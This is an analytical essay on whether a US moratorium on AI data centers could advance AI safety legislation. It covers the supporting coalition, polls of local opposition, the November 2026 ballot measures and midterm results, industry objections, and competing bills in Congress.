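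A moratorium can bring together people who would never join a campaign for compute thresholds. Levy reports that conservative ranchers and left-leaning environmental groups already oppose the same projects because they share worries about drought, pollution and shrinking farmland. Few people outside the field have an opinion about a threshold of 10^26 operations, but residents can see a data center, and a county board can vote on it within a month.

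Sanders pitches his bill to all of these groups at once. When he and Ocasio-Cortez presented it in March, he said that AI would affect privacy, emotional well-being, the environment and "even our very survival as human beings", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). The two argued that a pause would give lawmakers time to understand the risks.

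The coalition has grown quickly, mostly around household and environmental concerns. On June 11, more than 500 organizations asked Congress for a national moratorium, according to Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers*. They wrote mainly about energy, climate, water and electricity prices, but also about lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration. An AI safety law might not address any of these problems.

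Food & Water Watch, which organized the letter, also hosted a press conference at the Capitol on November 17. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup of new data centers* (2026) describes four current and incoming House Democrats calling for a nationwide freeze. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts said the White House was "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI", and Chellie Pingree of Maine talked about energy costs, the grid, pollution and health. Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, both newly elected, joined them. Lawrence is the best individual example of the coalition argument because he built his campaign on opposing local data centers and also called for a pause on AI development, according to Crowell & Moring.

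In her essay for Asterisk, Nat Purser calls the bill "a progressive policy grab bag" and argues that tackling safety, jobs and utility bills together makes Congress less likely to solve any of them. She points out that Sanders' statement on the bill mentioned the environment and electricity costs first and AI safety last. He also cited Denver's moratorium in support, although Denver had acted because of concerns about land use and electricity. She would rather have Congress protect whistleblowers, expand unemployment insurance and fund a stronger AI safety institute with the power to require evaluations.

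A reader replied under the essay that much of politics is uniting groups with different starting points, and gave the example of the YIMBY movement for more housing, which includes free-market advocates, developers, young renters and some socialists. But those groups all want more housing, so a law that allows it satisfies them all. Opponents of data centers agree on the ban but disagree about what should end it. A law that protected household bills and water supplies would satisfy many of them before Congress had done anything about dangerous models. The coalition is therefore better suited to starting a freeze than to using one to win AI licensing.

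### What voters oppose

Americans don't want data centers nearby, according to the polls below, which used different questions. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) reports the Gallup and NBC results, American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) reports ABC's, and KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* reports the Associated Press's. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* is by the researchers who conducted the August survey.

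| Poll | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | May 2026 | Building data centers in the local area | 7 in 10 opposed |
| Survey of 1,000 adults | August 2026 | Building data centers in the respondent's community | 65% opposed |
| ABC News | Reported November 2026 | Building more in the United States, and in the respondent's community | 66% and 72% opposed |
| Associated Press | November 2026 | A data center in the local area | About three-quarters opposed |
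| NBC News exit poll | November 2026 | AI and data centers as a factor in the vote | 56% said "crucial or major" |

ABC's two questions separate opposition to a nearby data center from opposition to building more anywhere in the country. The results differed by only six percentage points, which suggests that people weren't objecting only to having one nearby. Still, someone could oppose new data centers everywhere because of electricity prices without wanting to slow AI.

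The August survey comes closer to answering the question because it asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. About 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities, while 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. One respondent wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to an argument for licensing. The 13% figure probably understates concern about AI, since people asked about a building will think of noise and water first. Still, it suggests that fear of AI is not most opponents' main concern.

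In CBS News' exit poll, voters who thought AI did more harm than good also opposed local data centers, according to *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). This supports the idea that the two causes can share voters. But people can think AI is harmful without wanting the government to delay it, and none of these polls asked them to choose between a construction ban, a licensing law and a limit on training.

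NBC's 56% is particularly easy to misread because it combines AI with data centers, and "crucial" answers with "major" ones. It also doesn't show what those voters wanted done. In the Associated Press poll, only about a quarter called AI data centers "crucial".

### Forty of forty-one ballot measures

On November 3, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

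The approved measures included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria, all in Maine. Truthout reported that 82% of voters in Alhambra, California, and 77% in Edgewater, Florida, supported a ban. Voters had also favored limits in all six local contests held earlier in the year.

These results are impressive, but they are weaker evidence of national opinion than the tally suggests. The towns were not a random sample, since a question usually reaches the ballot where a project has already caused a dispute. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding, and many of the others were fairly narrow. According to National Law Review, the usual approach, especially in the Midwest, was to cap electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts. It lists the voters' main concerns as power, size, community input, incentives and the pace of approvals. A site just under that cap could still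 train a model above the American compute threshold.

### The case for building

Trump has kept defending data centers while politicians of both parties have backed away from them. In August he said that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" a large one for the jobs and taxes. The tax argument is stronger than the jobs argument. Most of the jobs promised for the project in Jay, Maine, would end with construction. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat who wants stricter rules, acknowledges that state and federal cuts have left local governments "desperate for revenue", as Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*.

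The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told the Los Angeles Times that a moratorium would limit internet capacity, slow critical services and eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs. Purser partly supports the worry about ordinary services, noting that AI made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025. However, existing sites would keep running during a freeze, so banks and hospitals would keep the computing they have, though they might pay more for it as AI companies competed for the same space.

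Interior Secretary Doug Burgum called a moratorium a "surrender flag" to China, and Democratic Senator John Fetterman agreed with him. The same objection applies to any rule that slows American developers, including a license or a compute cap, so supporters of those rules would face it even if nobody had proposed a moratorium.

After the midterms, Trump threatened to penalize American companies that build data centers overseas, according to Talking Points Memo. He wanted to keep construction in the United States. If such a penalty were in force when a later Congress passed a freeze, it would also make it harder for companies to avoid the freeze by building abroad.

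### What the election changed

The new Congress will be much friendlier to limits on data centers. By November 19, Democrats had flipped 44 House seats and nine Senate seats, giving them 56 in the Senate, according to American Journal News, a left-leaning outlet. They will also control at least 50 of the 99 state legislative chambers, for the first time since before the 2010 elections. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa campaigned on a data center moratorium and defeated Governor Greg Abbott, who had spent years attracting the industry before he paused its permits.

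Data centers hurt some Republicans. In an internal memo, the party's Senate campaign committee called them "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", referring to Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who later lost. A Hart Research exit poll publicized by the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue*, 2026).

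But CBS News (2026) found that the election was mostly a verdict on Trump and the economy. In the August survey, opponents of data centers were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. This correlation can't show how many votes the issue changed.

Even in the new Senate, a national freeze would be hard to pass. If all 56 Democrats supported it, they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, the delaying tactic that takes 60 votes to end, and eleven to override a veto. Fetterman's opposition raises each number by one. In late June, Ocasio-Cortez's bill had nine cosponsors, all Democrats (Broadband Breakfast, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). A few days later, Pallone's committee was preparing to vote on data center energy bills, none of which included a moratorium (Siegel and Portuondo,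 *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The election may have brought in more supporters, but nobody has yet tested that in a vote.

### Does it tie AI safety to one party?

Purser fears that a moratorium led by progressives could make AI safety a "left" issue when it needs support from both parties. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, warns more generally that badly designed efforts to restrain AI could cause backlash or polarization without making anyone safer. He still strongly favors giving governments the means to slow AI, and is relatively hopeful about domestic regulation.

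Some people who fear extinction from AI also avoid moratorium campaigns because they think complaints about data centers' water and energy use are exaggerated. They don't want the public to judge the case for AI safety by those complaints, since opponents could then dismiss a later licensing bill as another exaggeration.

Voters are less divided on data centers than this worry implies. In the August survey, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed local data centers. A sample that size includes only a few hundred Republicans, so the true share of Republicans opposed could be a little below half, but CBS News also found that most Republican voters were opposed. Republican Representative Nancy Mace has supported a moratorium in her state, South Carolina, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026).

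Members of Congress are more divided, at least over a national freeze, but AI safety bills have so far kept support from both parties. The FRONTIER Act reached the House after Sanders had introduced his moratorium and still drew cosponsors from both parties. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy have together proposed making companies liable for hacking by their AI agents. Purser herself acknowledges that the moratorium could push Republicans to think harder about AI governance. Nobody can know how many more members would have backed these bills if Sanders had not introduced his, but the backlash Purser feared had not appeared in support for them by November.

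### Acting on AI, or on electricity bills

Critics also worry that a moratorium would let legislators claim to have dealt with AI when they had only delayed some data centers. Brookings raises a similar concern, though about communities rather than extinction. It says that pauses may "temporarily quiet" residents, but will work only if officials use the time to collect data, make companies disclose more and bring residents into decisions. Companies keep much of the information about their sites secret, which makes it hard to estimate the sites' effects and feeds distrust. Calmer residents would be a setback for people who want AI licensing, because Congress would feel less pressure to do anything else.

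Most data center bills now moving in Congress deal with utility costs and the environment. On September 16 the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make state regulators consider charging large data centers for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats then blocked it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Murphy called it "fakery" because regulators would not have to adopt the charges. Evidently, a weak electricity bill can let legislators appear to act without passing stronger rules, just as easily as a moratorium can.

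Landsman plans to combine his proposals into one "mega" bill on electricity rates, water, secrecy agreements and the return of farmland. Representative Nanette Barragán wants sites above 50 megawatts to report their energy use, water use and pollution every year. Neither plan, as described in December, would require anyone to test an AI model. These plans are the best evidence that anger about data centers may lead to good rules for data centers but none for AI development.

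Yet the same Congress will have many separate AI safety proposals. Sanders followed his moratorium with a bill to ban superintelligence, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has built on it with a plan for an independent AI safety agency. Representative-elect Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, wants federal safety standards with independent checks. House Democrats are also considering a select committee on AI (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Barragán Wants the EPA to Publish Annual Data*). Legislators don't seem to have treated the moratorium as a reason to stop proposing other AI rules.

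### What AI leaders asked for

Some AI company leaders also want a slower pace, but they have proposed measures other than a moratorium. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. None of these steps would limit data center construction. Anthropic committed to the first on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI.

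Their companies need more computing, so they have an obvious interest in rules that don't restrict construction. There is also a good argument for their preference, because evaluators can examine the models that existing data centers run. But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise, and supporters of a freeze can reasonably ask what would make the companies accept a binding one.

Congress may have a milder way than a moratorium to put pressure on companies. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from data centers' costs. Developers would presumably welcome faster permits. Legislators could offer them only to sites whose frontier AI tenants accept independent audits, which would give companies a reason to support AI rules.
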